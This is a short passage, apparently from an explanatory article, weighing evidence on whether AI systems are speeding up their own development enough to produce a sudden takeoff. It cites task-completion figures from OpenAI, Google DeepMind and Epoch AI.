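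For these jumps to produce a sudden takeoff, each generation of AI would have to speed up work on the next. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. But in October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

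These statements are compatible if AI speeds up parts of the work while people, experiments and computing power still limit the overall pace. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work in November 2026. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its capabilities index.
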